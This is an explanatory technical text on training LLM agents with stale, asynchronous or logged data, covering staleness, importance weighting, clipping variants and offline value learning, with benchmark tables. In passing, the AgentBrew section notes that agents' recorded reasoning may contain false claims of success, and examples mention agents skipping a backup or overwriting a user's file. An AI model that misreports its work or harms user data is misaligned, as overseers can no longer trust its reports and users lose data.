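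*OffSeeker* (2026) argues that deep research agents, which search for information and write up what they find, can be trained without online reinforcement learning. The starting model makes several attempts at each task, a language model scores them, and the two best and two worst form four preference pairs. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on about 21,000 such pairs from roughly 5,000 tasks. Because the starting model wrote both sides of every pair, the data are fresh at least when training begins, and freshness helped offline training most in Tang's experiments.

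*Agentic-DPO* (2026) refreshes only part of each sample. At each point in a stored expert trajectory, the model being trained proposes its own next action, and DPO treats the expert's action as better. For example, if the expert opened the export file but the model proposes searching the wrong folder, the pair reflects the model's current mistake. The method never runs the proposed action, so it needs no environment. It made small agents better at using tools, talking to users and navigating web pages. But the model's action may be as good as the expert's, in which case training wrongly discourages it. The model also trains only in situations the expert reached, so it doesn't learn how to recover after searching the wrong folder.

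None of these studies varies only the age of an agent's samples, though Lanchantin and colleagues did this for chatbots. Testing this for agents with four copies of the example run, each with a different refresh interval, would take about 13,600 GPU-hours. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that would cost about $41,000, not counting the sandboxes.

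## Training on slightly outdated rollouts

Refreshing the samples only every few updates means the trainer waits less often for the slowest attempt, but generation and training still alternate. Asynchronous training runs both at once on separate machines. The generating machines use the last weights they received while the trainer keeps updating the model, so a trajectory is usually a few updates old when the trainer uses it. This training is still online because new samples keep arriving and the agent interacts with its environment, but it is off-policy.

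### From chatbots to agents

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues tried this in *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), when published RLHF systems were still synchronous. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs, one for generating responses and seven for training, using the DPO loss on new pairs ranked by a fixed reward model. In the synchronous version, the generating GPU and the training GPUs had to wait for each other, while the asynchronous version kept all eight working at once by training on responses from one update earlier. Both versions had a 57.2% win rate against human-written responses, as judged by GPT-4o, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time.

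On school mathematics, a smaller model trained in 129 minutes instead of 218 and solved 52.6% of the test problems instead of 52.2%. The paper describes the chatbot run as 38% faster, which is the time saved, and the mathematics run as 68% faster, which is the increase in speed. Measured as time saved, the two gains are similar, at 38% and 41%.

Another experiment deliberately made the samples older by having the policy generate $N$ batches at once and then train on them one by one, so the last batch was $N-1$ updates old. PPO did about as well with $N=2$ as with $N=1$, then got steadily worse up to $N=64$. Online DPO was least affected and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Performance dropped less for larger policies than for smaller ones, but using a larger reward model did not change the size of the drop.

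Asynchronous training has since spread to agents. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports updates about 1.7 times as fast as synchronous ones for models that run Python or search Wikipedia. For mathematics on six GPUs, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop in the time per update from 97 seconds to 26. Developers also use asynchronous training at full scale. GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, learned its agent skills with a method from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026).

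An agent's attempt can take longer than several updates. If an attempt takes 461 seconds and the trainer finishes an update every 84 seconds, both figures from earlier examples, the weights change about five times during the attempt. Many systems pass the new weights to attempts in progress, so the coding assistant might search the repository with version 100 of the policy and repair the monthly report with version 105.

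Li and colleagues divide the age of such a trajectory into two parts:

$$\text{staleness} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t)}_{\text{during generation}} \;+\; \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{while waiting}}$$

Here $v_t$ is the version that generated token $t$, $c$ is the trainer's version when the attempt ended, and $j$ is its version when it uses the trajectory. Suppose version 100 generated half the tokens and version 104 the other half, the trainer was at version 104 when the attempt ended, and it used the trajectory at version 107. The staleness is then $2 + 3 = 5$ updates.

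Rollouts become more outdated while people review them. At 84 seconds per update, a ten-minute review puts a rollout about seven more updates behind the current model, and a two-hour review puts it about 86 behind. Asynchronous training can continue during the review, while synchronous training has to wait, but both need the same hours of human work. Asynchronous training also doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed, and neither does semi-online training.

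### Why old samples need weights

Let $\mu$ be the behaviour policy, here an older version of the model, and $\pi$ the current one. The policy gradient is the average of a quantity $f(\tau)$, the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability, over trajectories from $\pi$. The trainer has only trajectories from $\mu$, but it can multiply and divide by $\mu(\tau)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[f(\tau)] = \sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\,\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\,f(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big[\rho(\tau)\,f(\tau)\big], \qquad \rho(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

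The environment's probabilities cancel, as in DPO, so the trajectory's importance ratio is the product of its per-action ratios. The formula holds as long as $\mu$ gives nonzero probability to every action $\pi$ might take.

These weights remove the drift in the earlier example of two equally good edits. The older model chose edit A 60% of the time and the current one chooses it 50% of the time. A therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 and B a weight of 0.5/0.4, and the average update becomes

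$$0.6 \times \tfrac{0.5}{0.6} \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.4 \times \tfrac{0.5}{0.4} \times 0.5 = 0$$

With long trajectories, the product of per-token probability ratios can become so large that a single trajectory outweighs the rest of the batch. If the current policy makes every token 1% more likely than the older policy did, a trajectory of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$. If it makes every token 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

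The problem remains when some tokens become more likely and others less, as happens in practice. Suppose each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight is $(1.1^2 + 0.9^2)/2 = 1.01$ for one token and again about 21,000 for a thousand. By a common rule of thumb, dividing the number of samples by the average squared weight gives the number of fresh samples they are worth. The 128,000 trajectories of the example run would be worth about six.

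### What each remedy distorts

Developers therefore accept some bias in exchange for less noise. PPO and GRPO usually weight each token by its own ratio instead of the product. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this corrects the choice of the next token but not how often the policy reaches that point. Suppose the older assistant searched the wrong folder in 30% of its attempts and the current one does so in 10%. Attempts that include that search still make up 30% of the data, even if every token after it has the right ratio.

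PPO's clipping uses the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A$, where $\rho$ is the token's probability ratio, $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. In both cases the policy has already moved in the right direction. But clipping does not limit the update from a token with a negative advantage and a very high ratio. If seven of the eight attempts in a group fail, each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.38, and a token in one of them with a ratio of 50 has a $\rho A$ of −19.

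Clipping makes training ignore many of the tokens on which the two policies differ most, and staleness makes these tokens more common. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) widened the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 on very stale data. This restored strong early learning, so the old samples were still useful, but a wide range also allows destabilising updates. The paper traces collapse to tokens with a low ratio and a negative advantage. These tokens are already much less likely under the current policy than under the old one, and training keeps lowering their probability.

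In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) replaced the fixed range with a limit on the average squared weight of a batch. Their method, M2PO, masks the most extreme tokens until the batch is under the limit. They report that this lowered the share of clipped tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%. In tests on six models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and eight benchmarks, M2PO trained stably and matched on-policy results with samples at least 256 updates old.

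That is the most optimistic result on how old samples can be, but M2PO has done less well in other researchers' experiments. When Li and colleagues let generation run only about eight updates ahead, M2PO averaged 38.8% on six mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for synchronous training.

GSPO, a variant of GRPO, computes one ratio for the whole response by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, which brings the weight of 21,000 back to 1.01. This ratio is much less noisy, but it no longer corrects for how often the current policy would produce the response. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), GSPO appeared as unstable as GRPO when models of 8 and 14 billion parameters were trained on very stale data.

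He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, keep the full product but limit its average over a GRPO group. Suppose four attempts have ratios of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 6.5, which average 2, and the limit is 1.2. Their method multiplies all four ratios by 0.6, so the group counts for less than it should, but its attempts keep their relative importance. Discarding every attempt above the limit would instead remove the last one and leave 19% of the group's total weight.

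With a fixed delay of 128 updates, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 59.0% of the problems on a mathematics test. Discarding attempts above the limit gave 55.4%, and plain GRPO gave 35.3%. Without the delay, all three did about equally well. However, these attempts were single replies. An agent's trajectory has many more tokens, so its product can be far more extreme.

Dropping the oldest samples avoids large ratios but, like cutting off stragglers, under-represents long attempts and hard tasks. Li and colleagues therefore adjust each sample's age before deciding what to drop. Time spent waiting in the queue counts in full, while age from generation counts for less if the updated model still gives similar probabilities to the text that older versions wrote. The share to drop depends on how many finished trajectories are in the queue. If the target is 100 trajectories and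 the queue holds 200, the system aims to drop half.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for each run's best checkpoint in the first 300 updates. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote single replies, and a 4-billion-parameter model could also run code.

| Training | Single replies | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, nothing dropped | 36.3% | 29.2% |
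| M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Dropping by plain age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Dropping by adjusted age | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Staleness did far more damage when the model used a tool. The two columns come from different models, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the expectation that an agent's samples go out of date faster. Adjusting the age helped in both settings and took only two seconds more per update than keeping every sample.

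Finally, the system can limit how far generation runs ahead of training. This avoids having to correct for very old samples, but a tight limit brings back the waiting. In a controlled test of limits up to eight updates, Li and colleagues found that larger limits slowed early learning, most clearly at eight.

As with refresh intervals, the right limit on staleness depends on the learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates $S$ between weight transfers, mainly on small Llama models. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/S$. If a rate of $10^{-6}$ is just stable with transfers every eight updates, transfers every sixteen would need a rate of about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The experiments used plain GRPO without extra corrections, so other methods may tolerate more staleness.

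### Synchronous training is partly off-policy too

Even a trainer that waits for every attempt to finish may not be exactly on-policy. Developers generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with other software, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in a different order and may store them with different precision. This leads to different rounding errors, so the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

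*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the difference for each sampled token:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{generate}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$\delta_t$ should be zero when the generator and trainer use identical weights and tokens. But if the generator gives a token a probability of 0.300 and the trainer gives it 0.303, the ratio is 1.01, as in the earlier example, even though the policy hasn't changed. This fault differs from the token drift that Kuaishou's team found, in which the trainer received tokens the model had never written.

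The mismatch can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks process a token.

### When the old probabilities are gone

In an asynchronous run, the mismatch between the two programs comes on top of staleness. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, split the total ratio accordingly:

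$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{software mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the generating software gave the token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the training software would have given it with the same weights. Guan and colleagues argue that the two factors need different limits. A mismatch between the two programs is an error in either direction, so its limit should be strict and symmetrical. Staleness partly reflects learning, so PPO's looser, one-sided clipping suits it better.

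By the time a long attempt reaches the trainer, the system has often overwritten the weights that produced its early steps, so $\pi_{\text{old}}$ may no longer be available. Many systems use the probability from a newer version instead, which moves some of the staleness into the mismatch factor.

To recover the exact value, developers can save old weights and reload them, keep a second model that computes the old probabilities, or pause the rollouts before every update and compute the probabilities while the weights are still in place. All three require extra time or hardware. Keeping a second model shortened a training step by about 7% with one split of the machines but lengthened it by about 7% with another.

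Estimating $\pi_{\text{old}}$ by averaging $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ takes little compute, but Guan and colleagues prove that it adds no information. For example, if a token has a mismatch of 1.25 and a staleness ratio of 0.8, the total ratio is 1, so $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ are equal. Any average of the two is then the same value, which makes the estimated mismatch and staleness ratio both 1, so neither problem is detected.

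They propose a moving average of the trainer's recent weights instead, which stays near the middle of the versions in use. If masking and clipping leave fewer than 90% of tokens active, the system resets the average to the current weights. They tested this with 4- and 30-billion-parameter models on simulated customer service, shop and delivery tasks, using attempts at most three versions old. The table gives the plain average of the success rates on the five task sets and the costs reported for the 30-billion-parameter model.

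| Source of the old probability | Success, 4B | Success, 30B | Extra memory, 30B | Extra time, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newer version | 39.4% | 42.3% | – | – |
| Average of old and current probabilities | 39.5% | 43.1% | – | – |
| Moving average of weights | 42.6% | 46.9% | 15 GB | 34 s |
| Saved old weights (exact) | 44.2% | 47.8% | 76 GB | 150 s |

The moving average recovered two thirds of the exact method's gain for the smaller model and about five sixths for the larger one. Most of the gain came from the shop and delivery tasks. On the customer service tasks, the moving average scored at most three points higher than using a newer version, and the paper gives no margins of error.

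### Learning from one attempt at a time

Hou and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing probability by having the generating software record each token's probability as it is generated. The trainer divides the token's current probability by the recorded one, and tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range contribute nothing to the update. The range was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for coding. This is much wider than PPO's usual range, but both limits apply whatever the sign of the token's advantage.

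Guan and colleagues warn against this single ratio, which would keep the token with a total ratio of 1. That is correct under the importance formula, because the current policy gives the token exactly the probability it had when the model wrote it. The argument for excluding the token is that a mismatch of 1.25 suggests a numerical error that may also affect the gradient.

The other change in Hou and colleagues' method, SAO, is to drop GRPO's groups. In an asynchronous system, seven finished attempts at the date-range bug grow stale while the eighth is still running. SAO makes one attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it ends. Without a group for comparison, it needs a value model, as PPO does. Much of the researchers' work went into making that model reliable. They update it twice per policy update and freeze its attention layers, which had caused unstable gradients. They also skip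 the environment's text when computing advantages, so the value just after a command links directly to the next thing the agent writes.

They tested a 30-billion-parameter model on two mathematics tests, for which it could run Python, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks.

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4% | 53.3% | 23.0% |
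| GRPO, usual clipping | 84.2% | 54.8% | – |
| GRPO, two-sided masking | 93.5% | 70.8% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 29.8% |

Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, so its scores are from just before the collapse. Masking at both ends accounts for most of the improvement in mathematics, and it doesn't require giving up groups. The two stable methods performed similarly for about 400 updates before SAO pulled ahead. On SWE-bench Verified, SAO leads by 2.8 points, or 14 of the 500 tasks.

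Training on single attempts would be most useful where an agent can't make several attempts at the same task, as when a deployed agent's user gives it each task once. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing assistant and a judge model that changed its preferred style twice. SAO adapted faster than a version that replaced the value model with the average of the last 128 rewards, which shows how much the method depends on the value model. In a similar comparison on AIME 2025, using the average of recent rewards for each problem gave 79.8%, slightly below the starting model.

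### Right weights, outdated advantages

All these corrections adjust how much each token counts, but Hu and colleagues point out that the advantage can also be out of date, because it depends on what the old policy did next. Suppose an old version of the assistant opened the right file and then made an edit that broke the monthly report. The current version is just as likely to open the file, so that action has a ratio of 1 and the stored failure counts fully against it, even though the current version is only half as likely to make the bad edit.

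Suppose the value model estimates a 50% chance of success at the start and 70% after the agent opens the file, but the agent then makes an edit and the attempt fails. The change in value is +0.2 for opening the file and −0.7 for the edit. With no discounting, the usual advantage of opening the file is their sum, −0.5, so training discourages a good action.

COPC, the method of Hu and colleagues, weights each later change by the ratio of the action that caused it:

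$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \sum_{j > t} \bar{\rho}_j\, \delta_j$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change in value at step $t$, including any reward, and $\bar{\rho}_j$ is a ratio clipped to between 0.80 and 1.28. Clipping changes the edit's ratio from 0.5 to 0.8, so the correction raises the advantage of opening the file only to $0.2 - 0.56 = -0.36$, rather than to the −0.15 it would reach without clipping. This leaves part of the error in place, but using the full ratios would bring back the noise.

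The two corrections also affect each other. If a token's weight $\rho$ is off by $\Delta$ and its advantage $A$ is off by $e$, their product is off by $\Delta A + \rho e + \Delta e$, so the effect of fixing one depends on how wrong the other is. In the team's tests, loosening the limit in the advantage correction improved results when the limit on token weights was strict, but worsened them when the limit on token weights was loose.

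The table compares COPC with other asynchronous methods. A 4-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems with Python and was trained on samples up to eight updates old. A 3-billion-parameter model answered questions by searching and was trained on samples up to 14 updates old.

| Training | Mathematics with Python | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| V-trace | 45.4% | 37.8% |
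| SAO | 47.9% | 39.8% |
| AReaL | 48.3% | 41.8% |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.1% | 40.8% |
| COPC | 50.3% | 44.6% |

Correcting the advantages added 2.2 points in mathematics and 3.8 in search, with everything else unchanged. V-trace, a method from 2018, also corrects for outdated continuations but did little better than PPO, so the benefit depends on how the correction works. Hu and colleagues ran SAO with a narrower range of ratios than its inventors use, so its low score is not a fair measure of the method. AReaL, which limits mismatch and staleness separately, scored slightly higher than SAO, which uses a single ratio, but the two differ in too many other ways to tell whether separate limits work better.

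Hu and colleagues also varied the staleness for the model with Python, and COPC's final accuracy on AIME 2025 was about the same from 8 to 64 updates. This is close to the missing experiment on the age of an agent's samples, but the model was small and limited to eight turns per task, and the result applies only to COPC, not to asynchronous training in general.

In search, most of the competing methods improved at first and collapsed late in training. So did COPC without the advantage correction.

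### Signs that a run will fail

A rising reward is weak evidence that an asynchronous run is stable. Song and colleagues found that the number of updates before a collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the rate might bring a run under the stability limit and prevent a collapse, or it might only delay the collapse from, say, update 400 to update 800, so that the reward curve looks healthy for twice as long.

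*BAPO* (2025) reports that under GRPO, using older samples tends to make the policy's choices lose variety faster, push more tokens outside the clipping range, and make training less stable. However, a low share of clipped tokens can occur even when training is about to fail. Hou and colleagues found that a PPO-style run with almost no clipping collapsed after about 90 updates because its one-sided rule left harmful tokens unclipped. It is safer to record the full spread of the ratios, including those of unclipped tokens, and the average squared weight.

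Another possible check is to compare the directions of successive gradients, which should be similar if the policy is drifting steadily one way. Song and colleagues' analysis suggests that a run can be unstable even when this similarity is low. The optimiser rescales each weight's step, so a group of weights can move steadily while contributing little to the raw gradient.

To tell the possible causes apart, the developer can compute $\delta_t$ with identical weights in both programs before training starts. Any gap at that point comes from the software, and a lower staleness limit won't remove it. If the gap is small but the ratios spread out during training, the developer can compare how long trajectories take to generate with how long they wait afterward. A shorter queue reduces long waits, and more frequent weight transfers or a lower learning rate can help when generation takes a long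 time. The lengths and success rates of dropped trajectories will show whether the system is discarding the hard tasks.

A short trial at the intended settings can still miss a late collapse. Hou and colleagues' GRPO run collapsed at update 160, so a trial of 150 updates would have missed it.

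## Learning from recorded agent trajectories without the environment

Even an asynchronous run that never collapses needs an environment in which the agent can make thousands of attempts, and many developers have only a log. For example, a company may have months of recorded sessions in which its staff or an earlier agent handled support tickets, but no copy of the ticket system where an agent can safely practise. Training on such a log is normally offline in all three senses, with no new samples, human labels or live interaction.

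### Copying the runs that succeeded

The simplest approach is filtered imitation, also called rejection sampling or filtered behaviour cloning. The developer scores each trajectory, keeps the best ones, and trains the model to predict the actions in them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau \in \text{kept}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Training only on the kept runs amounts to the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for those runs and 0 for the rest, applied to old data without importance ratios. It is also stable because it has no negative advantages. Negative advantages caused much of the trouble in asynchronous training.

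Filtered imitation, which trains an agent to imitate only successful runs, is surprisingly hard to beat. In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) treat beating it as a sign that a method's reinforcement learning is working at all. In the Agent Q experiments, imitating successful runs had already produced most of the improvement on the restaurant site.

The main weakness of filtering is that it wastes data. If an agent completes one task in ten, even a perfect filter discards 90% of the runs. It discards a run that corrects the date comparison but breaks the monthly report, including the search that found the right file. It also keeps every pointless step in the successful runs, and it keeps runs that succeeded by luck. In the earlier database example, 90% of the runs that skipped the backup succeeded, so the model would learn to skip it and never train on the runs that lost the user's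 data.

The filter also needs a reliable judge. In one test on Notion, a notes and database application, a judge model rejected nearly all of the recorded runs. Training on the few it approved lowered the agent's completion rate from 3.6% to 0%.

### Weighting each action

That test comes from *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which keeps nearly the whole log and decides how much to learn from each action. The researchers used the open model Qwen3-32B with GitHub, Notion and the database system PostgreSQL. The agent first explored each application with read-only calls, then proposed tasks that named real files or pages and attempted them. This produced about 8,500 trajectories, excluding those that reached the turn limit. The researchers had no automatic check of success and no human judgments.

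Because most attempts failed, AgentBrew rewrites the original instructions to match what the agent did. It removes the agent's reasoning, which may include false claims of success, and gives a language model the tool calls and their results. The model cuts each instruction down to what the agent achieved. If the agent corrected the export page but never touched the monthly report, the new instruction covers only the export fix.

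AgentBrew then measures how much each action reveals about the new instruction $\hat{I}$. Let $L_t$ be the negative log-probability that a reference model gives to $\hat{I}$ after reading the run up to step $t$. The credit for step $t$ is the drop in this number:

$$w_t = L_{t-1} - L_t$$

The table shows how this might work for the export fix. AgentBrew sets negative credits to zero and scales the rest so that the highest weight in each run is 2.

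| Action | $L_t$ afterwards | Credit | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3.0 | – | – |
| Searches for "export" | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Opens an unrelated file | 2.7 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Opens the export file | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Corrects the comparison | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The credits add up to 2.1, the total drop in $L_t$. Training is then ordinary imitation, with each action's loss multiplied by its weight. The unrelated file stays in the history, so the model learns to recover after opening it without learning to open it.

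Computing the credits for the whole log took about 36 GPU-hours. The table shows the share of test tasks each model completed, as measured by automatic checks that the researchers didn't use in training.

| Model | GitHub | Notion | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 10.7% | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| Imitation of the whole log | 14.2% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| Filtered imitation | 17.8% | 0% | 19.0% |
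| AgentBrew | 21.4% | 14.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5 | 64.2% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.7% | 53.6% | 57.1% |

Lyu and colleagues report that the average rose from 9.5% to 18.2%, although the three AgentBrew figures in the table average 19.8%. The test was also small. The percentages fit 28 tasks each for GitHub and Notion and 21 for PostgreSQL, which would mean the model completed 15 of 77 tasks after training with AgentBrew, compared with seven before training and nine after filtered imitation. Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, averaged 57.1% without any training on these applications. A developer who can use a frontier model would gain far more by switching to one than by training a model this way.

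A score that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks is better evidence for the method itself. On Notion, this score was 70.1 out of 100 with AgentBrew's credits, 61.6 when every action had the same weight, and 54.7 when the model rated its own actions. With the original instructions instead of the rewritten ones, it was 65.6.

The researchers also tested how much the poor runs contributed. They had GPT-5 rank the Notion runs by how well each run matched its instructions. Training on the top 15% gave a score of 61.7, and adding progressively worse runs kept raising the score, to 70.1 with the full log. The bottom quarter, which a filter would have discarded first, added three points.

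The processed data can also train other models. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on it raised average completion from 8.7% to 20.2%, without any new interaction.

However, an action can earn credit for revealing the task rather than accomplishing it. If the agent opens a bug report that describes the whole problem, $L_t$ drops sharply, leaving little credit for the edit that fixes the bug. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their credit is only a proxy for an action's quality. Since the weights are never negative, training also can't directly discourage a harmful action. If the agent overwrote the user's file on the way to the fix, the best this method can do is ignore that step. The weights also don't depend on people's opinions of the result.

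### Combining parts of failed runs

Value learning can even assemble a plan that no recorded run followed. Suppose the user wants a new test that reproduces the export bug, a corrected export page and a working monthly report. Each earns one point, and only a run with all three counts as a success. The log contains two runs.

| Step | Run A | Points | Run B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the test | 1 | Reads the code but writes no test | 0 |
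| 2 | Corrects the comparison | 1 | Corrects the comparison | 1 |
| 3 | Submits | 0 | Repairs the monthly report | 1 |

Both runs fail with two points. A filter would drop them, and they can't form a preference pair because they are tied.

Value learning instead estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It does this with the Bellman update:

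$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 in this example. At step 3, submitting is worth 0 and repairing the report is worth 1. Correcting the comparison at step 2 is worth its own point plus the value of the best action at step 3, $1 + 1 = 2$. At step 1, writing the test is worth $1 + 2 = 3$, and reading the code without a test is worth $0 + 2 = 2$. An agent that takes the most valuable action at each step will write the test, correct the comparison and repair the report, and earn three points.

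This works only if the value model treats the two runs as being in essentially the same situation after step 2. Their histories differ, but in both the report is broken and needs the same repair. The example also depends on giving points for individual requirements. If only complete success earned a reward, both runs would have scored zero, so every estimated value would be zero.

Value learning is also less affected by luck than filtering or comparing single runs, because $Q$ is an average over outcomes. With enough recorded runs of both kinds, the agent in the database example would learn to make the backup.

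### ILQL: value learning for language models

The maximum in the Bellman update is risky when the data come from a log. It covers every possible action, including those that nobody tried, whose values are guesses. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, avoid it with a method called ILQL. They train a second function, $V(s)$, to approximate the value of the best recorded actions, using what is called an expectile loss:

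$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{log}}\Big[\,\big|\kappa - \mathbb{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, $V$ is the plain average of the recorded actions' values. With $\kappa = 0.9$, the loss penalises $V$ nine times as heavily for being below an action's value as for being above it, which pushes $V$ towards the top. At step 3 of the example, the recorded actions are worth 0 and 1. Minimising $0.9(1-V)^2 + 0.1V^2$ gives $V = 0.9$, close to the maximum, without using the value of any unrecorded action. The other part of the loss fits $Q$ to the Bellman target:

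$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim \text{log}}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

ILQL doesn't train a new policy on these values. It trains a model $\mu$ to imitate the whole log and then adjusts that model's probabilities as it generates text:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\, e^{\lambda (Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

This has the same exponential form as the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, with the estimated advantage in place of the reward. If the imitation model is equally likely to submit the report or repair it, a multiplier of $\lambda = 4$ raises the chance of repairing it to 98%. The developer can change $\lambda$ without retraining.

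In ILQL, each token is an action. The imitation model gives even absurd tokens a small probability, and a greatly overestimated value could make one of them likely. Snell and colleagues therefore add a loss that lowers the values of tokens that don't appear in the log.

The ILQL experiments used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. In one task, the agent asks questions about a picture it can't see and loses a point for each turn in which the picture can't be identified from the conversation. A second version also penalises questions that lead to yes-or-no answers, although such questions are common in the recorded conversations. In another task, the agent writes Reddit comments and loses points for toxic ones. Scores closer to zero are better.

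| Method | Picture questions | With yes-or-no penalty | Non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −5.25 | −10.85 | −3.51 |
| Filtered imitation | −5.07 | −7.48 | −0.74 |
| Values without Bellman updates | −5.14 | −5.91 | 0.0 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | 0.0 |

On the original picture task, the logged behaviour was already close to optimal, and value learning did no better than imitation. Value learning helped a great deal once the reward favoured behaviour that was rare in the log. It would be useful to a developer whose users want something different from what the old agent did.

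But most of the improvement over filtering didn't require combining runs. The third method in the table only estimates how much reward followed each recorded action, then favours the actions with higher estimates. With the yes-or-no penalty, this accounted for 1.57 of ILQL's 1.91-point lead over filtered imitation. When the penalty also covered answers such as "I can't tell", the Bellman update accounted for more of the lead, 1.06 of 2.56 points.

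### ArCHer needs the environment

*ArCHer* also uses Bellman updates, but its main version keeps interacting with the environment. It is off-policy because it repeatedly trains a value model on all earlier interactions, which it stores. The value model treats a whole turn as one action. The policy then writes new turns in stored situations, and a policy gradient makes the turns with higher estimated values more likely. The value model can score these turns without running them, so the method needs fewer live attempts.

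In a game of Twenty Questions, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach the same score that PPO reached with more than 100,000. Zhou and colleagues note that ArCHer still takes thousands of interactions, and that only about a hundred may be available when the agent interacts with a person.

They also ran a small offline experiment on a fixed log of the same game. The agent loses a point for each question, so a score of −20 means it never guessed the word.

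| Training on the log | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation | −16.8 |
| Filtered imitation | −15.4 |
| Weighted imitation, values of the recorded behaviour | −14.5 |
| Weighted imitation, values from an expectile loss | −14.1 |
| Policy gradient, values from an expectile loss | −20 |

The two weighted versions imitate recorded turns, giving more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage. As in the ILQL results, estimating the value of the best actions, rather than of the actions the recorded agent went on to take, added little. The policy gradient had worked well with live interaction but failed completely on recorded data, because it let the policy choose turns that were not in the recordings.

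### Why developers rarely use value learning on large models

The failure occurs because the policy tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.65 on average, and the policy will pick that action. With live interaction, the agent would then try the action, get a lower reward than expected and correct the estimate, but it cannot do this when it learns only from a log. ILQL's expectile loss reduces the problem but still favours high estimates, whether the action was good or the estimate was wrong.

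The Bellman update then includes the inflated value in the target for the previous step, and that step adds its own error. If each of 30 steps added 0.15, the value of the first action would be too high by about 4.5, in a task where the largest possible reward might be 1.

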